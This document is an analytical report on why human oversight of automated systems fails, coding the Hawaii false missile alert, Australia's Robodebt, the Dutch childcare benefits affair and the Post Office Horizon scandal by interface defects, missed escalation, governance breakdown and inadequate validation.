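# Organisational failures and interface defects in documented AI incidents

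## What counts as an organisational failure and what counts as an interface defect

Human oversight of an automated system is the set of arrangements that let people monitor the system, judge its outputs, and correct or stop it. It includes the nurse who checks the dose on an infusion pump, the official who reviews a computer-generated debt notice before it goes out, and the managers and regulators who decide whether the pump or the notice should be used at all. Governments rely heavily on the idea. The EU's AI Act, the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the OECD's AI principles all use the term, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that its meaning is often vague or disputed.

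An incident is an event in which an automated system caused or contributed to harm. Some databases also count near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. People tend to explain an incident by looking at either the interface or the organisation around it. The interface is the displays, controls and alerts that people had to work with. Organisational explanations concern who had the authority to stop the system, whether anyone had tested it properly, and what happened to the warnings. The evidence comes from public inquiries, accident investigations, medical device reports, AI incident databases and developers' own disclosures. Several of the best-documented cases, including the false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018, involve ordinary software with no machine learning.

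The diagnosis matters because the remedy depends on it. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) discusses a US missile strike in February 2026 that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a targeting database that had listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. Santoro argues that a human operator reading the same entry would have made the same mistake, so reforms aimed at the AI would not fix the cause. He distinguishes bad information from bad systems, not interface defects from organisational failures, but the same concern applies here because a better interface would not fix a manager's failure to act on a warning.

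### The oversight sequence and where it breaks

When oversight works, five things happen in order:

1. A sign of trouble appears.
2. Someone notices it.
3. That person passes it on.
4. Someone with authority decides what to do.
5. People change the system or stop it.

A driver who brakes goes through all five steps alone in a second, while in a government department they can take months and involve a dozen people. Most of the ways the sequence can fail fall into four types, and the step that fails is a fair guide to the type.

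*Inadequate validation* damages the first step. An organisation starts or keeps using a system without adequate evidence that it works for the intended purpose and setting, so the sign that a test would have produced never appears. For example, a hospital might buy a fall-prediction score built on the records of patients in their forties and use it in a geriatric ward without first testing it on that ward's records.

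An *interface defect* is a flaw in a display, control or alert that leads a user to misread the system's state or makes the right action hard to take. It usually occurs at the second or fifth step. For example, a water plant's monitoring screen might keep showing a sensor's last reading in green after the sensor has failed, so an operator who checks it every ten minutes sees a normal value.

In *missing escalation*, someone notices a warning sign, but it does not reach a person with the authority to act, or it reaches such a person and they do not act on it. For example, a clerk notices that an automated billing system is sending demands to people who have died. She emails her team leader, who means to raise it at the next meeting but forgets.

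*Governance breakdown* means that responsibility, authority, resources or independent checks were absent, unclear or overridden. It most often shows at the fourth step, though it can weaken any of them. Suppose one city department buys a program that times the traffic lights, another runs it, and a contractor maintains it. If the program starts giving pedestrians only four seconds to cross, each of the three believes that one of the others has the power to switch it off.

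The last two types are easy to confuse. A case counts as missing escalation only if a particular person saw a particular warning, while governance breakdown requires a gap in the arrangements but no warning. A case can have both. Interface defects and organisational failures can also overlap, since someone in the organisation chose the display. If the water plant never tested its display with a dead sensor, the case has an interface defect and inadequate validation, and the record should show both.

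### Why one incident has several causes

The psychologist James Reason gave safety research its standard terms for these failures. *Active failures* are the errors and violations of people in direct contact with the work. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* places them at the "sharp end" of an organisation, where doctors, nurses, pilots and engineers work and a mistake has an immediate effect. *Latent conditions*, often called latent failures, come from the "blunt end", where administrators, regulators and governments make wrong decisions that weaken the organisation's defences before anyone at the sharp end makes a mistake. Reason compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up.

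Reason's scheme puts interface defects and organisational failures in the same category. The review *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* counts flawed technological design among the latent failures, alongside poor management decisions. A bad screen and an absent supervisor are both conditions that somebody set up in advance, while the operator's click is the active failure. An investigator who moves from "the operator erred" to "the screen misled the operator" has therefore already traced the active failure back to a latent one, and there may be earlier causes to find. *It is time to talk about people* describes Reason's contrast between a person approach, which blames whoever stood closest to the error, and a system approach, which considers all the contributing factors.

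*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, calls for explanations that go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational structures. Her model, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety constraints, the limits within which a system has to stay. The person or machine enforcing them needs a goal, a way to observe the system, a way to change it, and a correct picture of its state. If any one of these is missing, control fails, even if no part has broken. Leveson applies the same analysis to the operator, the operator's manager and the regulator.

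Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They stress that accidents can occur when every component meets its specification, and they object to the Swiss cheese model because it assumes that failures are random. Holes in different layers of defence can have a common cause, in which case counting the layers makes a system seem safer than it is.

An incident usually has several *contributing factors*, which are conditions without which the harm would have been less likely or less severe. A case can therefore belong under more than one of the four failure types.

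Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which helps with the remedies. In their account, control is operational, takes place before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect and repair failures and create incentives to prevent future ones. Human oversight in the broad sense defined above covers both.

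### Found, not found, or not examined

So that cases can be compared, each failure type in each case gets one of three values: *found*, *looked for and not found*, or *not examined*. A failure type is marked *found* only if the investigators reported it, so a reader's suspicion does not count. It is marked *looked for and not found* only if there is some sign that the investigators checked for it. If they did not mention it, it is marked *not examined*.

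The third value is needed because investigations often don't address a type of failure, and this is easily misread as evidence that the failure was absent. Suppose that ten investigations all examined the interface and six found a defect. Three of the ten also found a missing escalation, one looked for one without finding it, and six did not look. Scoring those last six as absences would make interface defects appear more common, by six cases to three. But three of the four investigations that looked for a missing escalation found one. The true number across all ten could be anywhere from three to nine, so we can't tell which type is more common.

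Investigators leave questions unasked for ordinary reasons, such as a narrow mandate, but also because of their theory of accidents. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure of an analysis, and through it the results. *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* covers 37 events in one hospital and notes that earlier studies had concentrated on active errors and paid less attention to management and organisation. Its researchers used a scheme with categories for both, and recorded organisational processes about as often as decision errors, each at a rate of roughly 48%. The sample is small, but a scheme limited to staff errors could not have shown that the two rates were similar.

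### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an inbound ballistic missile, with an instruction to take shelter and the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". A correction went out over the same channels 38 minutes later. Fortune (2018) described a video of children being lowered into a storm drain for safety.

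Popular accounts blamed a drop-down menu, saying that a worker at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had meant to select the test alert but selected the real one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications networks, sent investigators and published its *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018) on 10 April. Two FCC officials had already presented findings. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave the commissioners the preliminary results on 30 January, and McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, previewed the final ones for the Senate on 5 April.

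The software was poor. Live and test alerts were in the same drop-down menu, behind the same log-in. Whichever the officer chose, the program displayed the same prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and gave no further chance to read the text. Wiley contrasted this with the common industry practice of putting the live system behind a separate log-in choice or in a separate application. Other products also mark test screens with watermarks or colours.

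But the officer at the terminal said he had not made a slip. The midnight shift's supervisor had decided to spring a drill on the day shift at the handover because a real alert would be hard to handle then. The supervisor telephoned the watch room, posing as US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between, contrary to the agency's script, it contained the text of a live alert, including "this is not a drill". The officer wrote afterwards that he had heard that sentence but not "exercise". He later told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (*Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*) that he had been "100 percent sure" the threat was real.

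If the officer really believed that a missile was coming, as he claimed, the menu's design hardly affected whether he sent the alert, because he would have picked the live alert from any menu and clicked "yes" at any prompt. He refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said that the investigators could not fully evaluate his claim. Wiley did note that the officer correctly recalled the words "This is not a drill", but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since the alert he had just sent contained the same sentence. Everyone else on duty who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise.

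The day supervisor misunderstood a spoken word at the handover, thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, and so was not in position to correct the officer when the drill began. The agency also had no rule requiring a second person to approve a missile alert. Wiley listed this first among the missing safeguards, and McGinnis inferred that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, since only one officer was mistaken. Her argument holds whether he misheard the recording or misclicked the menu, so the governance finding is more secure than the interface finding. There was a reason to let one person send an alert. A missile leaves only minutes to respond, the agency's checklist noted the urgency of getting the message out, and a second approval would take time in a real attack.

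In the 38 minutes that followed, the first three steps of the oversight sequence went quickly. The officer's own phone sounded at 8:08, and by 8:09 the head of the agency had told the governor. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but did not inform the public, because a cancellation does not generate an all-clear. They spent the next quarter of an hour telephoning counties and broadcasters and posting on social media, and did not meet to discuss a proper correction until 8:27. According to Wiley, the agency had no procedure for a false alert because it had not anticipated that it might issue one. Governor David Ige acknowledged this in Honolulu Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018): "We were not prepared for that."

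Kroll and colleagues' objection to random holes applies here. An agency that had never imagined sending a false alert had little reason to write a correction, put an all-clear in the menu or rehearse either. The gaps occurred together because they came from the same omission.

The FCC's investigation of the false Hawaii missile alert gives an example of a factor that was looked for and not found. Hara (2018), in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, the second of the state's two reviews, had observed that key officials could not reach each other because the mobile networks were saturated. The final FCC report addressed this but did not find that congestion had kept the state agency's staff from contacting other authorities to correct the alert, according to the extracts in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018).

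In *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, Oliveira (2018), a retired brigadier general and the state's first investigator, blamed insufficient management controls, poor software design and human factors. He also asked what people had known beforehand. The agency's Preparedness Branch had already identified the need for an "all clear" message in the checklist, but the formal review after December's exercises did not mention developing one. Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency had written the procedure in the preceding two months. Staff had asked many questions about the checklist and got no answers. Colleagues also said that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and his poor performance was on file, yet he was still at the terminal. The colleagues' statements should be treated with some caution,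 because they made them after the event to an investigator examining their own shift. Wiley's and McGinnis's accounts include none of these findings.

One disagreement remains, over the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the platform that relays such alerts. Oliveira found that the Hawaii agency had wrongly believed it must consult FEMA before sending a correction. Ten months after the alert, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported the opposite in *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018). Staff said they knew they didn't need permission but thought it prudent to seek advice. However, the report also records that a deputy chief in Hawaii had first written of "getting authorization" from FEMA, and that FEMA asked him to change the wording, which favours Oliveira's version. The disagreement matters little,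 because the calls to FEMA took up only about four of the 38 minutes.

The case codes as follows.

| Failure type | Value | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Interface defect | Found | Live and test alerts shared a menu and a prompt (Wiley); the menu had no all-clear (Oliveira). The effect on the delay is clear, the effect on the sending unproven. |
| Governance breakdown | Found | No second approval, no supervisor at the drill, no procedure for a false alert (Wiley, McGinnis). |
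| Missing escalation | Found | The need for an all-clear and the staff's questions led to no action in time (Oliveira). |
| Inadequate validation | Not examined | The agency had switched to new alert software in mid-December. None of the investigators reported whether it tested the software first. |

The interface entry is open to challenge because DHS OIG stated that the alert did not result from the software shortcomings FEMA had been raising with vendors, including unintuitive interfaces and missing preview and cancel functions. But the inspector general was examining FEMA and gave no argument for the statement. The FCC's investigators had watched a demonstration of the software, and Oliveira independently reached a similar view of it, so the entry remains "found".

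The main problem with the checklist was that it contained no response to a false alert, so there was none to test. The governance entry already covers this, which is why the validation entry is not stronger, although one could call the procedure poorly tested. Staff had practised the checklist 26 times, but Oliveira found that they had not run it the same way each time, and on 13 January the drill ended at step seven of twenty, well short of standing down.

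An inquiry into the Hawaii alert that stopped on the first day would have recorded an interface defect, left the other three types blank, and recommended a clearer menu. If it had stopped at the written statement of the officer, whom the agency dismissed, it would have dropped the menu and recorded only that he misheard a recording. The FCC's preliminary findings at the end of January support two of the four types, interface and governance, and leave escalation unexamined. Scoring that blank as a "no" would imply that nobody had raised a concern, when staff had been asking about that very checklist and getting no answers.

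## Public inquiries: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the Post Office Horizon system

The officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators had to rely on a written statement he had given his own agency. A public inquiry with full legal powers can summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand documents, and inquiries have therefore produced some of the fullest accounts of how warnings pass through large organisations. Three of them deal with automated systems that led officials to accuse innocent people of owing money. The Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits under its Robodebt scheme, the Dutch tax administration reclaimed childcare allowances, and the British Post Office pursued its branch managers for shortfalls in their accounts.

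### What an inquiry can compel, and who decides to hold one

A royal commission is Australia's most powerful kind of inquiry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 200 notices demanding information and 180 demanding documents. It obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Six years earlier the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government departments, had used his statutory powers to request legal advice about the scheme from a department. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the department withheld some of what he requested. He had relied on the department to tell him what advice existed.

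People who challenge automated decisions in court face the same difficulty. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, coded 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers who had obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who had obtained none succeeded in one of 11. The figures don't show that access to evidence wins cases, because the second group is very small and, as Stewart warns, selection effects almost certainly lie behind the gap.

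Ministers usually decide whether to set up a public inquiry. They are more willing when media coverage is heavy and less willing when the allegations involve a minister. In May 2022 an Australian Senate committee argued for a royal commission into Robodebt in its report *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), but the government's own senators dissented. The government lost power that month, and its successor opened the commission in August. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls the commission a key election commitment.

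The Dutch parliament could open an inquiry itself, without a minister's consent. In Britain, the government set up a Horizon inquiry in September 2020 without the power to compel witnesses to give evidence. The government gave the inquiry that power in June 2021, after the Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions.

In all three countries, a court had found or the government had conceded that something was badly wrong before the inquiry started. The inquiries explained failures that other people had spent years proving. Inquiries are more likely to find that warnings were not escalated, because a scandal in which nobody had complained for years would be unlikely to get an inquiry at all. The ignored warnings in these three cases are therefore weak evidence of how common ignored warnings are elsewhere.

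### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings each fortnight, and the Social Security Act 1991 bases each payment on what they actually earned that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the program divided the employer's figure evenly between the fortnights and calculated a debt from those averages.

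Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. For the other half she earns nothing, claims a benefit and correctly declares that she has no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so the program treats her as having failed to declare A$500 in every fortnight in which she claimed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter, which explains how the scheme arose. The practice of comparing tax and benefit records predated Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details before anyone raised a debt.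 Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases, and the projected savings depended on processing them without staff involvement.

Recipients were now the last human check. They had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years before, although DHS's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. By January 2017 the press had also reported non-financial harm, including families receiving debt notices at Christmas and a young man's suicide.

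Warnings about Robodebt began before the scheme started. Several involved the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law.

| Date | Who raised the warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, had reservations about the lack of testing with policy, legal or outside experts | Her colleague Jason Ryman shared them but felt under time pressure to proceed |
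| November 2014 | DSS's in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation | DSS told DHS that the law would have to change |
| February 2015 | DHS passed this on to two ministers, including Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services | Morrison agreed that the departments should work on the legal change; by 3 March the Cabinet proposal said that none was needed |
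| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the Minister for Human Services about false debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| From 2017 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | DHS corrected the individual cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible | DSS neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it |
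| March 2019 | Government lawyers told DHS that it had no statutory basis for one woman's debt | DHS recalculated her debt as zero and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt | In November the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone |

The first row comes from Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023), which also describes staff who felt silenced when they voiced concerns. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports the commission's view that there is no evidence the legal advice of November 2014 reached DHS at the time. The substance of the advice did reach DHS, since its own minute to ministers in February 2015 mentioned the need for legislation.

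The Cabinet paper left out the warning in that minute. Officials removed any mention of averaging and wrote that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. The Royal Commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal had really changed, since it had the same number of reviews and nearly the same expected savings.

#### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

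The Ombudsman was one of two independent bodies that had a chance to stop Robodebt. He opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 after a large number of complaints. The Department of Social Services (DSS) obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. DSS gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld an earlier one from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said the Department of Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures, although the plan had always included that opportunity.

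The Ombudsman's staff had drafted a passage on the scheme's legality, but the acting Ombudsman left it out of the April 2017 report. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the commission's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good". Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Australian Government's response to the commission noted that most of the people Robodebt targeted were targeted after early 2017.

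Louise Macleod, a former senior official in the Ombudsman's office, told the commission that the office would have publicly called for the scheme to be scrapped if it had seen the 2014 warnings, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Some of the emails the commission showed her were new to her, but her claim is hard to accept in full because the office received the 2014 opinion before it reported. It had two contradictory opinions and chose not to raise the question of legality. DSS's concealment made this mistake more likely, but the Ombudsman could still have avoided it.

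The tribunal did its job in individual cases, but its first-level decisions were not public, so one recipient's win did not help the next. DHS should have referred the decisions it disagreed with to DSS, which could consider an appeal. An appeal might have produced a ruling that applied to everyone. DHS avoided the risk of such a ruling by correcting one debt at a time.

#### What the 2026 findings change

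The Royal Commissioner made findings against six people in a sealed chapter and referred them to Australia's anti-corruption agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled DSS officers preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It differs from the Commissioner on the other four, including Morrison, concluding that they did not engage in corrupt conduct. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* says investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise the advice was misleading.

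Both accounts find a failure to escalate, but at different levels. In the royal commission's account, the minister knew about a legal obstacle and let it drop, whereas in the later account, officials stopped the warning before it reached him. The remedies also differ, because a rule that makes ministers read legal advice is useless if officials remove the advice first. The royal commission's recommendations address this by requiring departments to attach any legal advice about the need for new legislation to the Cabinet proposal itself.

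#### The screens and the letters

Robodebt also had interface defects. Nobody tested the online screens with their intended users before the launch, because DHS had scheduled that work for 2017. The system sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice if an employer's name appeared in two slightly different forms. DHS's own compliance officers struggled with the system.

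One screen in the Robodebt system led directly to false debts. It showed recipients an employer's name and their total earnings and asked them to confirm both. Many did, because the total was correct for the year. Nothing warned them that the system would then spread the total across fortnights in which they had not worked. By 27 January 2017, the system had raised debts based on this averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed. Some of them had confirmed the total, but others had never received the letter because it went to an old address, so the share of debts caused by the screen is unknown.

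Other defects were deliberate. To save money, DHS managers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. This fits the definition of an interface defect because it made the right action hard to take. Better screens would have prevented many of the false debts, but the method behind them would still have been unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

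The Dutch government pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the amount afterwards. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves and be able to prove it. For years the tax administration's benefits office applied an all-or-nothing rule, reclaiming the entire year's allowance if a parent could not account for the whole of her own contribution. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 would owe the full €10,000. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

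The tax administration had also used a machine-learning risk model since 2013. The model was trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

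The case that exposed the Dutch childcare benefits affair began with an agency that officials selected themselves, although the model is often blamed for the whole affair. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they used it. The model made some families more likely to face a review, and the all-or-nothing rule then turned small gaps in the paperwork into ruinous debts, however the review had started.

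A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began challenging the Eindhoven decisions on the families' behalf. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote an internal memo concluding that the office had acted wrongly towards the families and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice. That August the National Ombudsman, in *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, examined the cases of 232 of the families and also called for compensation, but the office still didn't pay. Members of parliament and journalists kept pressing the issue from 2018, and an official advisory committee found institutional bias in November 2019. Parliament did not learn of Palmen's memo until 2020.

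In December 2020 a parliamentary committee under Chris van Dam concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. At the time it put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but it later recognised more than 40,000. In February 2024 a second committee, with full powers of inquiry and a much wider remit, warned in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law") that something similar could happen again.

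Judges played a different role in the Dutch affair than in Robodebt. In Australia, tribunal members ruled against averaging and the department ignored them. The highest Dutch administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed course only in October 2019. Before then, a benefits official who asked whether the rule was legal would have been told, on the court's authority, that it was, so escalating concerns about the rule itself would not have helped much. Palmen's memo, however, concerned the treatment of particular families, and her managers could have acted on it at once.

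The Dutch childcare benefits affair also had an interface defect, although the parliamentary committees concentrated on law, policy and politics. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who reviewed high-risk applications were not told why the model had scored them so high. This makes it hard for reviewers to disagree with a score and encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Amnesty did not measure how often reviewers deferred to the model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

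In December 2024 Palmen became the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents. Early in 2025 another committee under Van Dam proposed ways to speed up the payments, which many families were still waiting for.

### Post Office Horizon

Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches under contract. From 2000 they had to use Horizon, a computer system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and operated. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster compared these figures with the cash and stock in the branch. If cash was missing, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

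Faults in the Post Office's Horizon system sometimes created false shortfalls in branch accounts. People who ran branches paid these shortfalls from their savings, lost their branches or went to prison. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself over several years, acting as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor.

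A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which argued that Horizon was robust and that carelessness or crime explained the shortfalls. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, had not been remotely robust and that its replacement also contained significant bugs. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party should advance a realistic case with carefully considered evidence. They had an obvious interest in the result, but the Court of Appeal relied on the judgment when it quashed the 39 convictions in 2021.

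#### Who knew about the faults

Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, questioned Horizon's figures from 2000. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. In May 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, but the Post Office still insisted that the system was sound.

Fujitsu's support staff knew that Horizon had recurring faults, because they kept a Known Error Log to help them recognise them. In autumn 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a fault that had affected about 60 branches. It occurred at the end of a trading period, when a subpostmaster cancelled one step at the wrong moment. The shortfall vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central accounts. According to the note of the meeting, the subpostmaster would receive no prompt and would believe that the branch had balanced. The note also listed a possible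 effect on legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data, but the prosecutions continued after the meeting.

Subpostmasters also could not see when someone accessed their accounts remotely. The Post Office said for years that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, contradicted this on BBC television in 2015, and Fraser accepted that Fujitsu had been able to insert or change transactions without a subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original system, such a change could appear under the subpostmaster's own user name, which would mislead anyone investigating the branch about who had made it.

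The Post Office's lawyers learned enough in 2013 to justify reopening past cases. In July Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office had hired, issued an interim report describing two faults that had affected 76 branches. The firm said it had not yet found system-wide problems, and the Post Office emphasised this statement. A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office on prosecutions, wrote that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, had given expert evidence in trials without disclosing faults he knew about. Clarke advised that this put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. In August he warned it about a reported instruction to shred minutes of meetings on Horizon's faults. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting in the following years, but the people it had already convicted did not see Clarke's advice until late 2020, during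 their appeals.

#### The Dalmellington fault

In October 2015 a subpostmaster from Dalmellington in Scotland was moving £8,000 in cash to a smaller outreach branch. She scanned the barcode on the pouch and pressed "enter" to confirm that it had arrived. The screen did not move on, so she pressed the key again. Each press recorded another delivery, until Horizon showed four deliveries totalling £32,000 and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

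This is an interface defect in the strict sense. The user misread the system's state because the display didn't show that her first key press had worked. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 similar duplicates over the previous five years. The Post Office or the branch had already corrected the accounts in 108 of them. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, heard about the Dalmellington case in 2016 through a former subpostmaster's blog and asked for an explanation. A colleague ordered an urgent review and soon afterwards told staff to stand down.

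No conviction is known to have rested on this fault, although it is sometimes presented as a cause of the prosecutions. It belonged to the version of Horizon introduced in 2010, and most of the convictions came earlier. Routine corrections repaired the damage in 96 per cent of the duplicates that Fujitsu counted. So a repeated key press did not have to ruin anyone, as long as someone compared the two branches' records and accepted that Horizon might be wrong.

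For shortfalls in general, that often did not happen. Several arrangements turned a wrong number on a screen into a criminal charge:

- Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. To start the next trading period, a subpostmaster had to pay the amount or accept it as a debt, and a dispute meant telephoning a helpline.
- Some people who could not pay entered cash they didn't have so that the accounts would balance. That is false accounting, a crime, and easier to prove than theft.
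- Subpostmasters had little data with which to find the cause. Fujitsu could charge the Post Office for requests for detailed audit records, and whether this discouraged requests was one of the disputes before Fraser.
- English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster in Hampshire, recalled that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

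The lack of a dispute button in Horizon matters more here than the stuck screen at Dalmellington. Without one, subpostmasters had to choose between paying money they did not owe and signing accounts they knew to be wrong. If they could have recorded "I do not accept this figure", they would have had less reason to falsify anything, and investigators would have had a list of disputed shortfalls to compare. The omission was also a management choice, since the Post Office decided what Horizon would let a branch do.

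The public inquiry into Horizon, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covered compensation and the harm people suffered, and it linked at least 13 suicides to the affair, based on accounts from families and others. Williams left who was responsible to a later volume. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice had asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

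### Coding the three cases

The three cases code as follows, by the same rule as the Hawaii alert.

| Failure type | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface defect | Found. Untested screens, and no warning that the system would average a confirmed total | Found, by Amnesty. Reviewers saw no reasons for a high score | Found. Repeated key presses, vanishing shortfalls and no way to record a dispute |
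| Missing escalation | Found. Legal warnings from 2014 onwards led to no change until 2019 | Found. Managers did not follow the 2017 memo | Found. Faults discussed in 2010 and the advice of 2013 did not reach defendants |
| Governance breakdown | Found. Officials misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman | Found. Officials, lawmakers and courts all upheld a ruinous rule | Found. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted on the strength of its own system |
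| Inadequate validation | Found. DHS launched the system without properly evaluating its pilots | Not examined. The regulator assessed the lawfulness of using nationality, not the accuracy of the scores | Found. The original system stayed in use for a decade although it was not robust |

Eleven of the twelve entries are "found", so the coding cannot be used to rank the causes. A review of nearly a million documents is likely to find evidence of almost every kind of failure. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without one of the failures.

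Without the interface defects in Robodebt, more people would have supplied payslips and there would have been fewer false debts, but DHS would still have been averaging unlawfully. If the legal warning had stayed in the Cabinet paper in March 2015, ministers would have had to ask parliament to change the law retrospectively or abandon averaging. The Dutch reviewers could have made better decisions with reasons beside each score, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have produced large debts. A better screen in Horizon would have prevented some false shortfalls, but not those caused by faults deeper in the software.

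In these three cases, the organisational failures explain more of the scale and duration of the harm than the interface does, although the interface explains much about which people were affected. This judgement depends on counterfactuals that no inquiry tested, and it is least secure for Robodebt, where the screens and letters led to so many people having their income averaged.

### What the terms of reference and the documents leave out

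An inquiry's terms of reference limit what it can examine, and someone other than its chair usually writes them. The British government's original terms for the Horizon inquiry excluded the Post Office's prosecutions. Under those terms, the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, could have examined the software and the managers who defended it, but not how the Post Office turned accounting shortfalls into criminal charges. The government widened the terms in 2021.

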